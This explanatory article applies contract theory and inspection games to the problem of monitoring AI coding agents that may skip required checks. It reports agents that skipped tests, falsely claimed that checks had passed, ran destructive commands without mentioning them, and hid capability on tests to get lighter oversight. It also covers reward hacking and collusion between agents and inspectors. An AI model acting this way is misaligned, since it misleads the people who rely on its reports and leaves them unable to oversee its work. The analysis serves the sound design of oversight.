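# Delegating to AI agents when violations are hard to verify: one-shot contracts, repeated interaction and dynamic monitoring

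## Delegation, hidden deviations and incentives for AI agents

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority over how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries to the definition, which distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up work. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates the task and sets the rules. The agent is the party that does the task, here an AI system acting with some freedom.

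Economists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year's economics prize, attributes the difficulty to a conflict of interest combined with imperfect observation. It gives the example of car insurance, where a driver with full cover has less reason to be careful. Full cover would do no harm if the insurer could see every careless act and refuse to pay for the resulting accidents. It would also do no harm if drivers were equally careful whatever they stood to lose.

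Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, distinguish hidden information, which the agent holds about itself before the work begins, from hidden action, which is what it does once it has the task. The concern here is hidden action, which creates the problem economists call moral hazard. They illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds; any other find is worth $500. A miner on a fixed wage bears the cost of effort and gains nothing from it, so the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. If the owner pays a bonus only for $2,000 finds, effort raises the chance of earning it by one third, so the bonus must be at least three times the miner's cost of effort to motivate hard work. With a bonus of $100, the miner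 works hard and the owner's expected profit after paying it is about $1,433.

The bonus works because both sides can see the gold. Much of what a principal wants from an AI agent can't be measured this way, and rewarding only the measurable part can make matters worse. The Royal Swedish Academy gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who then spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking. A coding agent that is rewarded when someone accepts its code has a similar incentive to neglect the checks it should run first.

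### The running example

A software company gives programming tasks to a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on its own. The company's rules require the agent to check each change before submitting it by running the project's tests and a linter, a program that scans code for mistakes and style problems. The agent earns 8 for each task whose result the company accepts. A task costs the agent 4 if it runs the checks and 2 if it skips them. The company accepts the result either way, because it can't tell at that moment whether the agent ran the checks. The units are arbitrary and could stand for money or for reward in training.

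A deviation is an action by the agent that breaks the principal's rules, in this case skipping the checks. The agent's payoff is 8 − 4 = 4 if it complies and 8 − 2 = 6 if it deviates. The deviation gain, g, is the agent's extra payoff from deviating on one task, before any penalty, so g = 6 − 4 = 2.

The company inspects a randomly chosen 20% of tasks, a share called the audit rate, a. An inspection can miss a deviation. For example, rerunning the tests shows whether the code passes now, but not whether the agent ever ran them. The detection power, d, is the chance that inspecting a deviating task reveals the deviation, which is 0.5 here. The detection probability, p, is the overall chance that the company flags a deviation. If the company never flags a task by mistake, p = a × d = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The false-alarm rate, q, is the chance that the company flags a compliant task as a deviation,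 and it starts at zero in this example.

| Per task | Agent runs the checks | Agent skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment on acceptance | 8 | 8 |
| Cost to the agent | 4 | 2 |
| Payoff before any penalty | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of a flag | 0 | 0.1 |
| Payoff after a flag | – | −2 |

The sanction, S, is what the agent loses on the current task when the company flags a deviation. Here it is the whole payment of 8, and the agent has already spent 2, so it ends at −2. Together these terms form a one-shot contract, meaning that rewards and penalties depend only on the current task and a flagged deviation does not affect later ones.

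The example also assumes that the company will inspect one task in five. This requires commitment, the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to an inspection or reward rule. A company that saves money on every audit it skips may lack that ability. The flat 20% inspection rate is the simplest schedule. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. In dynamic monitoring, the timing or intensity of inspection depends on the agent's record, the stakes or the date.

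The numbers above are invented, but the behaviour has been observed in real agents. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents real issues from open-source projects with written rules for AI contributors. Without being prompted, the agents ran a required check in 4% of runs with GPT-5.3-Codex, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 92% with GPT-5.5. Each figure is based on about 25 runs.

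These agents probably were not weighing gains against penalties. Across all the types of rule in the study, the agent never opened the file containing the rule in 242 of 248 violations. But ignorance of the rule does not fully explain the violations. When the researchers copied the rule into a file that the agents load automatically, the rate of checking barely changed, whereas a single message after the run, naming the broken clause, raised it to between 90% and 100%. The word "deviation" should therefore not imply a motive, and g = 2 in the example means only that skipping the checks is less work for the agent.

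### Provable, noticeable and invisible breaches

A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to whoever enforces the contract, such as a court, an arbitrator or a platform that holds the payment. A principal may notice a breach but be unable to prove it, or may not notice it at all.

Compliance with some instructions, such as a required style for function names, can be checked from the files an agent produces or changes. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such instructions are in context files, the standing documents (often named AGENTS.md) that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. In a sample of 84 files validated by hand, 1,145 instructions were explicit and asked for something concrete. A reader could judge compliance with 585 of these, about half, from the agent's files alone.

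A language model sorted the full collection and marked 88% of instructions about implementation details as checkable in this way, but only 25% of those about building and running the software. The model tended to mark too many instructions as checkable, so both figures are probably too high. An automatic pipeline produced an acceptable checking script for only 63% of the instructions marked as checkable, though it used a small open model and a stronger one might well do better.

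The principal can see other breaches but cannot prove them to a third party. Suppose the company's engineers see in their own session log that the agent never ran the tests. The agent's provider disputes this, and the log cannot settle the matter because it sits on the company's servers, where the company could have edited it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, study business dealings in which the supplier's actions are unobservable and the results are "observable but not verifiable". A formal contract doesn't help there, because its terms must be ones that a third party can verify afterwards. The parties must rely on a relational contract, an informal agreement that holds only while the future relationship is worth more to each side than breaking its word today. This condition applies to the principal too, since a buyer who has promised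 a bonus for good work can refuse to pay it.

In repeated interaction, the discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one, taking into account the chance that there is a next period. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 now. The continuation value, V, is the value to the agent of still being in the relationship at the start of a period. Under a trigger strategy, the principal cooperates until it flags a deviation and then withdraws, for instance by sending the agent no more work, so an agent that deviates risks losing that value. Such an arrangement can last only if it is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

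Some breaches leave no trace that the principal sees. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but Voria and colleagues point out that nothing in the resulting files shows whether the agent did it. Yang and colleagues write that violations of open-source contribution rules also "leave barely any trace", and that the only evidence a reviewer gets is a ticked checkbox. Unseen actions may also do harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, observe that a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without any sign of it in the finished code. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The sample was not meant to be representative, but the result suggests that how carefully developers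 review code is a poor guide to how carefully they review actions.

The agent's own report only partly fills this gap. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 10 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work recorded a failure to follow instructions about verification. Some agents claimed that all checks had passed when checks had failed or the necessary tools were missing; others ran narrower checks than the task required. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports more reassuring results. It compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted three faults: claiming that tests pass without having run any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI committed one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the 14 configurations never did. With three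 runs per scenario, the study could easily have missed a fault that occurs once in fifty tasks.

Both Parikh and Yang's team could see what maintainers cannot because they kept the command logs. Whether a breach is invisible, noticeable or provable thus depends on the records as much as on the breach. With a log, the principal can notice an omission that would otherwise be invisible, and may be able to prove it if a party that both sides trust holds the log. In the running example, withholding the 8 under a formal contract requires proof, so the example assumes that a flag from an audit counts as proof. Without an audit, the deviation stays invisible.

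### How a consequence reaches an AI agent

A human contractor who forfeits a fee loses money. For an AI agent, "losing 8" has to be defined more specifically. It could mean a lower reward in training, fewer permissions or resources at run time, or a lower payment or a liability for the provider.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it with rewards. They adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that conduct that earned a high reward becomes more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which pits an AI solver against an AI auditor, places penalties at this stage. The 8 in the example would then be reward points, and the sanction would be to remove them from a flagged attempt. Points cost the developer nothing to give or take away, but they affect the agent's behaviour only on later tasks, and a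 company that rents an agent from a provider usually has no access to the weights.

A principal can change an agent's permissions and resources without changing its weights. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, lists levers such as the model tier, the depth of reasoning, the memory allowance, the tools the agent may use and the level of verification. For Su, a lever is an incentive only if it meets three conditions. First, the principal must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it when deciding. Second, it must depend on verified outcomes and not on the agent's own claims. Third, it must affect the agent's options or payoff, since a budget that the agent cannot spend changes nothing. Encouraging or threatening words in a prompt fail the first two conditions.

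In Su's experiment, which comprised 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success, which fits the point about words. Allocating resources by task raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This second result is not evidence that the models responded to incentives, because extra computing helps a model with hard tasks whether or not the prospect of getting it affects the model's behavior. The evidence that linking resources to past conduct reduces cheating comes from a simulation in which Su specified how the agent responds.

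*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) puts training rewards and permissions into one framework, in which the designer attaches a payoff to every action. Training allows graded payoffs, while permissions can only allow or forbid an action. A company that penalizes an agent by revoking its right to submit code can keep the penalty small only by revoking the right for a short time or for some tasks.

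Payment and liability affect the incentives of the firm behind the agent. Liability here means a duty to compensate for the harm, which can exceed the fee for the task. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to spend on the task, while the principal sees only the final output. If the bill depends on computational effort that the customer cannot observe, the moral hazard is severe. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) likewise models the provider as the party with the hidden action, under monthly subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access. The running example fits a flat fee of 8 per accepted task, where the provider saves 2 in computing costs by skipping the checks.

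Economic theory applies most directly to this last channel, since the provider is a firm and cares about money in the ordinary sense. But the provider does not run the checks itself. Losing a fee changes the agent's conduct only if the provider responds by retraining, reconfiguring or replacing the agent. A designer who relies on payment therefore needs to examine both how the customer's payments affect the provider and how the provider's response affects the agent.

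### What "AI preferences" can mean

Assigning an agent payoffs of 4 and 6 implies that it in some sense prefers 6. Bergemann and colleagues give two interpretations of this preference. In the first, an AI system's preferences are literally its rewards. They add that developers build up these rewards in complicated ways, first for predicting text and then through later adjustments, so the resulting preferences are often opaque. In the second, "AI preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are consistent and stable, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some utility function, without knowing how it works inside. Economists do the same with human bidders when they design an auction without a theory of the brain.

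Agarwal and colleagues use a narrower, operational definition, under which an agent is "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more likely. This does not require the model to reason about rewards.

The readings give the same g = 2 different contents, and they call for different evidence:

- Read literally, skipping the checks earns the agent 2 more in reward, net of costs. A developer could confirm this by inspecting the reward scheme, if the scheme is simple enough to inspect.
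- As shorthand for behaviour, the agent skips the checks when the expected penalty is below 2 and runs them when it is above 2. An experimenter could estimate g by varying the penalty and recording where the agent switches.
- In the operational sense, training without audits makes skipping more likely. The test is to train the model and measure how often it skips before and after.

How well the behavioural reading fits AI agents is an empirical question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, as well as work that disputes whether their preferences are stable or can be steered. The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Hadfield and Koh warn that the findings may not carry over to later generations. Their comparison of an agent's reward to an incomplete contract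 depends less on the generation of model. A designer cannot specify everything that matters, just as contracting parties cannot foresee every contingency, so an agent may optimise very well for something the designer did not intend.

None of these readings of g requires the agent to have feelings or needs, and Su explicitly makes no such claim. So g can still be meaningful if AI agents lack self-interest, but the designer has to show that the agent's conduct changes when the payoffs do. An estimate of g based on a provider's computing bill measures what the provider saves when the agent skips the checks. The model's own tendency to skip them could be stronger or weaker than that saving suggests, or absent.

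## Testing whether a single-task contract can secure compliance

In the running example, the agent earns 4 if it runs the checks and 6 − pS on average if it skips them, where p is the detection probability and S the sanction. Running the checks pays at least as well when 4 ≥ 6 − pS, which simplifies to pS ≥ 2. For any deviation gain g, the one-shot condition is

pS ≥ g

so the expected loss from deviating must be at least as large as the gain.

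The company's contract fails this condition. The company flags 10% of deviations and withholds 8 for each, so an agent that skips the checks gains 2 and has an expected loss of only 0.8. It earns 5.2 on average by skipping them, so it does. With the same sanction, the company would need p to be at least 2/8 = 0.25. Since an inspection catches a deviation only half the time, the company would have to inspect at least half of all tasks.

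It could also change something other than the audit rate. The table shows how much each quantity would have to change if the others stayed the same.

| Quantity | Now | Needed for pS = g |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate (a) | 20% | 50% |
| Detection power (d) | 0.5 | 1.25 (impossible) |
| Sanction (S) | 8 | 20 |
| Deviation gain (g) | 2 | 0.8 |

Better inspections alone would not be enough, because even flawless inspection of one task in five produces an expected loss of only 1.6. A faster test suite would work if it cut the agent's cost of complying from 4 to 2.8, because the gain from skipping the checks would then fall to 0.8. When the gain exactly equals the expected loss, the agent is indifferent. Economists usually assume that it then does what the principal wants, but a designer should keep the expected loss somewhat above the gain.

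The same inequality appears in several fields. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that people commit a harmful act only if their gain exceeds the fine times the probability of paying it. Agarwal and colleagues define an AI solver's "deterrence margin" as the audit probability times the difference between its rewards for aligned and misaligned answers, minus its gain from misaligning. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, find the same condition in services that run language models for customers. The provider posts a deposit and loses part of it if a random re-run shows that it substituted a cheaper model.

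### Replacing inspections with larger sanctions

The condition depends only on the product of p and S, so a principal can lower one and raise the other to compensate. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) applies this reasoning to law enforcement. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources elsewhere. Catching offenders takes police, courts and juries, whereas a fine mostly just transfers money. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment therefore saves money without changing the number of offences. If this argument is taken to its limit, the best policy is a probability of conviction close to zero and a very large punishment.

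Suppose an inspection costs the company 10. With a sanction of 8, the company can secure compliance by inspecting half of all tasks, which costs 5 per task. With a sanction of 200, it needs to inspect only 2% of tasks, and the cost falls to 0.20 per task. With a sanction of 2,000, it needs to inspect only 0.2%, at a cost of 0.02 per task.

Becker gave reasons not to take this trade to its extreme. People with judicial experience commonly held that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and early estimates for seven felonies in the United States supported this view. In an expected-utility model, such offenders must like risk, and a remote chance of a severe penalty deters them less than a good chance of a mild one. The best policy for them combines a moderate probability of conviction with a moderate punishment. Becker also noted that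 judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders facing high sanctions may work harder to avoid detection. In both cases p falls as S rises, so raising S deters less than it would if p stayed fixed.

An AI agent may not be neutral towards risk. Training that maximises expected reward should in principle make it so, but a model learns only from penalties that actually occur. At an audit rate of 0.2%, the company flags one deviation in a thousand, so a training run with 500 deviating attempts would have a 61% chance of containing no flags.

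Very large sanctions also leave little room to penalize worse violations more heavily. If the penalty for skipping one check is as large as the penalty for skipping all of them, an agent that has skipped one has no reason to run the rest. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this as marginal deterrence, one of several reasons for keeping fines below the maximum.

### What limits the sanction

According to Polinsky and Shavell, Becker did not formally consider an upper limit on fines. Their own model caps the fine at the offender's wealth. The enforcer sets the fine at that cap and spends on detection only as much as is worthwhile, which is usually too little for full deterrence. The last offenders to be deterred gain nearly as much as they harm others, so deterring them achieves little but still costs money. Similarly, a company whose agents skip a slow test suite on trivial edits may reasonably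 tolerate some of these violations.

Contracts often limit the sanction further. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard assumption of limited liability, under which the principal can withhold payment but can't make the agent pay, so the sanction can't exceed the payment for the task. With many AI services, the principal can withhold even less, because providers usually charge by the token or by subscription, whatever the result.

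The company can raise the limit by paying more. If it paid 20 per task and withheld all of it after a flag, the condition would hold at the present audit rate, but every task would cost an extra 12. Keeping the payment at 8 and inspecting half of all tasks would require 0.3 more inspections per task, so higher pay is cheaper only if an inspection costs more than 40.

The company can also secure compliance without raising its average payment. Dütting and colleagues explain that when the agent chooses between two actions, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome that is the strongest evidence of the desired action. In the example, that outcome is a clean inspection, which happens on 20% of tasks if the agent runs the checks and on 10% if it skips them. Suppose the company pays 40 for each task that passes an inspection and nothing otherwise. Running the checks earns the agent 0.2 × 40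 − 4 = 4 on average, and skipping them earns 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2. The agent complies, and the company still pays 8 per task on average.

This contract has three weaknesses. The provider works unpaid on four tasks in five, which a large provider can absorb but a small one may not be able to. The company owes money only when it inspects, so it saves 40 each time it secretly cancels an inspection of compliant work. The contract is also fragile, which Dütting and colleagues find is true of optimal contracts generally. If inspections found 20% of deviations instead of 50%, skipping the checks would earn 4.4 and the agent would deviate again.

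A deposit raises the maximum sanction without raising the fee. If the provider puts down 12 for each task and forfeits it together with the fee of 8, the sanction is 20. But a deposit that covers many tasks can shrink with each penalty, which weakens later sanctions. Suppose the company always pays the fee and takes a tenth of the remaining deposit, initially 200, for every flag. The sanction is 20 for the first flag and 18 for the next, so the expected loss from skipping the checks drops from 2 to 1.8, while the agent still gains 2 each time. Shang and colleagues found this weakness in three services for verifiable AI inference. All three satisfied the one-shot condition, yet the researchers calculated that a provider that always cheated would earn about 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. Taking the whole deposit at the first detection removes this advantage.

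The agent, or the firm behind it, must also be willing to accept the task. If the company never flags compliant work, the size of the sanction doesn't matter to an agent that intends to comply. If the company flags compliant work with probability q, that agent expects to lose qS and accepts only if 4 − qS is at least what it could earn elsewhere. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and nothing to earn elsewhere, it refuses the task if the sanction exceeds 400. A risk-averse provider will refuse at a lower sanction.

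A model in training may be able to avoid the work by abstaining, even though it can't reject the contract. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model without an auditor, it ended up abstaining on nearly every problem.

Sanctions imposed in training are limited in size because very large rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores highly with poor or incoherent output. Developers usually keep a model close to the version from which training started, to preserve its command of language, but very large rewards outweigh this constraint. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore confines rewards to a range between 0 and a fixed bound.

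Because of the restraint, the model also does not switch abruptly from skipping to complying at pS = g. In the formula that Wang and colleagues use, training multiplies the odds of one action over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the restraint. At pS = g the difference is zero, so a model that skipped the checks 90% of the time would continue to do so. If β = 1, as in their worked example, and the payoffs in the running example are treated as reward points, inspecting every task would give compliance an advantage of 2 points and reduce skipping from 90% to about 55%. The exact figure depends on the scale of the rewards, but overcoming a strong habit of skipping requires an expected sanction well above g.

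All these limits matter more as p falls, because the sanction needed is g/p. At p = 0 no sanction is enough. Dütting and colleagues give the general result, which Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991: no payment rule can induce an action if another action that takes less effort, or a random mixture of such actions, produces the same distribution of outcomes. If the company never inspects, or if its inspections cannot reveal whether the agent ran the linter, the outcome is "accepted" either way, and an agent that skipped the checks receives the same payment as one that ran them.

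### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A principal that does not inspect the work might instead pay for the agent's report. Suppose the company adds a bonus of 3 whenever the agent reports that all checks passed. The agent can report this whether or not it ran any checks, so the bonus does not reduce the gap of 2.

A bonus for reported success can make matters worse. Suppose one task in five fails the checks. An agent that runs the checks and reports truthfully loses the bonus on those tasks, an average loss of 0.6 per task. An agent that skips the checks and always reports success collects the bonus every time. The bonus therefore raises the gain from skipping the checks from 2 to 2.6 and encourages false reports.

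Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes verification, which concerns the claims an agent can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the agent did. For example, an agent could substantiate its claim that it ran the tests with a signed record from a test server that it cannot alter. The company could then pay for the record, which an agent that had skipped the tests could not produce.

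### The Bergemann, Koh and Morris mechanism

Bergemann and colleagues offer the strongest static scheme for AI agents, covering agents whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. Tian, who extends the analysis over time, treats it as the closest benchmark. Their mechanism for a single agent runs as follows:

1. The designer commits to a rule for recommending actions and to a schedule of rewards.
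2. The agent reports its type, meaning its preferences, its beliefs, the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. The report need not be a statement; a score on a capability test also counts.
3. The mechanism recommends a plan of action based on the report.
4. The agent privately learns more about the situation and acts.
5. The agent receives a reward that depends on its report, its action and the state of the world, the facts that determine which action was right.

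The agent must find it best both to report honestly and to obey the recommendation. Testing these requirements separately is not enough, because an agent that gains nothing from misreporting alone or disobeying alone may still gain from doing both. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation. For example, a coding agent might deliberately do badly on a capability test, receive the light supervision meant for weak agents, and then use abilities that nobody is watching for.

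Misreporting is limited because an agent can hide a capability, for example by deliberately failing a hard test, but cannot fake one. Bergemann and colleagues work out the effect of this limit in a simple setting. The agent should choose a number equal to a state between 0 and 1, but a model with bias b aims too high by b. The designer can cap the number.

Suppose a weak model can reach at most 0.6 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong model can reach 1 and has a bias of 0.5. A designer who knew this would cap the weak model at 0.6 and the strong one at 0.5. But then the strong model would underperform on the capability test to get the higher ceiling. To prevent this, the ceiling must never fall as measured capability rises. If more capable models are less biased, the designer can meet this requirement and still do as well as if each model's type were known. A single ceiling for all models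 works just as well as one based on test results if more capable models are more biased.

With several agents, the designer can score each agent's report against the others' reports. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, two agents receive signals about a state that is high or low with equal probability. If the state is high, both receive H. If it is low, one of them, chosen at random, receives H and the other receives L. An agent with H therefore believes that the other has H with probability 2/3, while an agent with L knows that the other has H. The designer pays each agent according to how well the belief implied by its report predicts the other's report. If the other agent is honest, an agent with H expects a score of 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for lying, and an agent with L expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases, and the designer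 can multiply the scores until this difference outweighs any benefit from lying.

The result needs strong assumptions. The designer must know which beliefs go with which type, and rewards must cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit, whereas Wang and colleagues impose a bound. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion between agents to future work.

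The software company's difficulty is in securing obedience. Peer scores compare reports with one another, so they need no outside evidence, but they secure only honesty about types. Obedience comes from another part of the reward schedule, which attaches an infinitely negative reward to every action other than the intended ones. To apply that penalty, the designer has to know which action the agent took. Bergemann and colleagues classify the case where the designer can measure neither the action nor the state as "Futile". A designer who can measure the state exactly but not the action can elicit the agent's beliefs about the state, but can't separate agents by preference or capability.

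In the running example, whether the code passes its tests is part of the state, and whether the agent ran the tests is the action. Even a company that knew everything about the code wouldn't know whether the agent had run the tests, so it couldn't reward the agent for running them. A second agent that watched the session could supply that evidence, but it would be an inspector with its own incentives. Tian's extension allows for a hidden action after the report, but its basic model also takes the monitoring technology as given. The scheme uses evidence about actions well, but the company has to obtain that evidence some other way.

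In practice, the company can get the effect of an infinitely negative reward without detecting violations by making them impossible. It could run the tests on its own server and refuse any submission that fails them, so that the tests run whatever the agent's incentives are. This works for tests and linters, but not for an instruction such as "consider how the change affects other users".

### A test for one-shot contracts

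Before relying on a contract for a single task, a designer can ask four questions:

1. **Does any evidence differ between compliance and deviation, and will whoever enforces the contract accept it?** If not, p is zero and no payment rule works. The designer must create a record, block the deviation or look beyond the single task.
2. **How large could g be?** The designer should use the tasks on which deviation is most tempting, and, for a trained model, add a margin for habit.
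3. **How much can the principal actually take for one flag?** This includes the withheld fee, the deposit and any damages it could collect. A deposit that shrinks with each flag counts at its reduced value.
4. **Is pS at least g, and would a compliant agent still accept the task?** A low estimate of p is the safe one to use here, because inspectors easily overrate what they catch.

In the running example, the enforcer accepts the evidence and a compliant agent is willing to work, but the agent's expected loss from a violation is 1.2 less than its gain. Unless the company inspects more or collects a larger sanction, it has to make up the difference outside the task, for instance by withholding later work from a flagged agent.

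## Giving the inspector a reason to inspect

Auditing half of all tasks would remove the agent's gain from skipping the checks, but only if the audits happen. If the agent always complies, the audits find nothing, and whoever does them still bears the expense. Suppose the company hands the job to an inspector, who could be an employee or a second AI model. The inspector pays 1 for each audit and earns 10 for each violation found, and nobody has committed to an audit rate. Economists call this an inspection game.

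### The inspection game

Each cell in the table gives the agent's payoff, then the inspector's. An audit finds a violation half the time, so an audited violation costs the agent 4 on average and earns the inspector 5, less the cost of the audit.

| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs the checks | 4, −1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent skips the checks | 2, 4 | 6, 0 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the inspector audits every task, the agent runs the checks. Auditing then loses money, so the inspector stops. The agent then goes back to skipping the checks, which makes auditing profitable again.

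The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side varies its behaviour in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. The derivation takes two steps:

1. The agent is indifferent when the one-shot condition holds with equality, a × 0.5 × 8 = 2, so a = 50%.
2. If the agent skips the checks on a share x of tasks, an audit earns the inspector (x × 0.5 × 10) − 1 = 5x − 1 on average. Not auditing earns 0, so the two are equal when x = 20%.

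With k for the inspector's cost per audit and r for its reward per catch, the general solution is

a = g/(dS) and x = k/(dr)

The audit rate depends on the agent's payoffs, and the violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. If the violation rate rose above 20%, the inspector would audit everything and the agent would violate less. The inspector would stop auditing if the rate fell below 20%, and violations would then rise again.

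### The penalty paradox

Suppose the company doubles the sanction from 8 to 16. The agent is now indifferent at an audit rate of 2/(0.5 × 16) = 25%, so auditing falls by half. Violations stay at 20% because the formula for x does not include the sanction. With fewer audits, the number of tasks with an undetected violation rises from 15 to 17.5 per 100. The company's only benefit is that it spends less on audits.

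Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, credit this argument to George Tsebelis, who used it to criticize Becker's model of crime. Becker treats the probability of detection as fixed from outside, but police officers and prosecutors respond to the amount of crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, suggests that the argument could also explain why many field studies fail to find that harsher punishment reduces crime.

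The paradox requires a sanction that is already large enough to deter the agent when every task is audited, which here means more than 4. Raising the sanction from 3 to 5 would cut violations from 100% to 20%, but raising it further would not change the violation rate.

The inspector's reward must also be independent of the sanction. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of the game in which an employer who catches an employee shirking keeps the wage. The equilibrium rate of shirking is the inspection cost divided by the wage, so a higher wage reduces shirking. If the inspector in the running example kept the withheld payment instead of earning 10, violations would be 25% with a sanction of 8 and 12.5% with a sanction of 16. But an inspector that keeps withheld payments also gains from false accusations.

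### Laboratory tests of the paradox

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another over 30 rounds, with the thief gaining 5 points and the victim losing 10. The others could pay 5 points to inspect someone and earned 10 for catching a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. In theory, the heavier punishment should have left theft at 50% and reduced inspection from 83% to 20%.

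Theft and inspection both fell under the severe punishment. In the group that began with the mild punishment, theft typically made up 54% to 66% of decisions under that punishment and 33% to 46% under the severe one. Inspection fell from around 50% to around 35%, a much smaller drop than predicted. A second group that faced the punishments in reverse order showed the same pattern. Harsher punishment therefore deterred theft, partly because inspectors kept inspecting more often than the equilibrium predicts.

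Rauhut and Junker attribute this to bounded rationality. Simulated players matched the human data when random noise made up about half of each decision. Without noise, they reproduced the paradox on average, with large swings in both theft and inspection. These players only averaged their own past experience and did not reason about their opponents. An AI agent and an AI inspector that learn from rewards resemble them in that respect, so the human results are weak grounds for expecting higher penalties to work on such AIs.

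Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deter violations. Game theory predicts that result for their version of the game. It also predicts that bonuses for compliant people encourage violations. If the authority pays the bonus whenever an inspection finds compliance, inspecting becomes more expensive and is worthwhile only when there are more violations.

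In the 2016 experiment, employers inspected 70% of the time and employees shirked 46% of the time, while the prediction was 75% for both. Shirking fell to 29% when employers could add a punishment of their own choosing after an inspection, and to the same level when they could add a reward instead. It fell to 15% when they could give rewards without inspecting first. But these employers learned from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, and needed the inspection only as proof. The software company has no such information about skipped checks. Each employer and employee also interacted repeatedly, which gives both sides reasons to cooperate that are absent from the one-shot game.

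### Committing to an audit rate

If the company can bind itself to audit 50% of tasks, or slightly more, the agent runs the checks every time. The audit rate is about the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but violations fall from 20% to zero. Larger sanctions also become useful again, because with a sanction of 16 the company can commit to auditing only 25% of tasks and still get full compliance. The penalty paradox therefore arises because the company can't commit to an audit rate in advance.

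The promise is hard to keep once the audits cost 0.5 per task and find nothing. The company could have a program select tasks at random and audit them automatically, with a log that the agent's provider can inspect. It could also delegate the audits to a supervisor who is paid separately. Agarwal and colleagues note that economic models support such delegation as a way to restore commitment, although the supervisor and the agent could then collude.

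Commitment causes a different problem when the company can also choose what it pays after an inspection. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who gets a free first signal about the work and can buy a second opinion. For example, a customer of an AI coding service can compile the code for free or pay a programmer to review it. The principal moves first by announcing payments and inspection probabilities, and the agent responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the principal chooses the best such contract given the agent's response.

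They prove that no best contract exists whenever the principal would want to use costly random inspections. The previous section's contract, which pays 40 for a clean inspection and nothing otherwise, shows why. If the company audits 10% of tasks instead of 20% and pays 80 instead of 40, the agent's expected payoffs stay the same and audit costs halve. The company can then move to 5% and 160, and so on without end. Such contracts soon exceed any real budget, and they deter any agent that is even slightly risk-averse.

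Garbuz and colleagues restore an equilibrium with either of two restrictions. Under one, the agent never earns more after an inspection than it would have without one. If the company pays 8 for uninspected work, an inspection can then cost the agent at most 8, and the audit rate can't go below 50%. The company could lower that rate only by raising the fee on every task.

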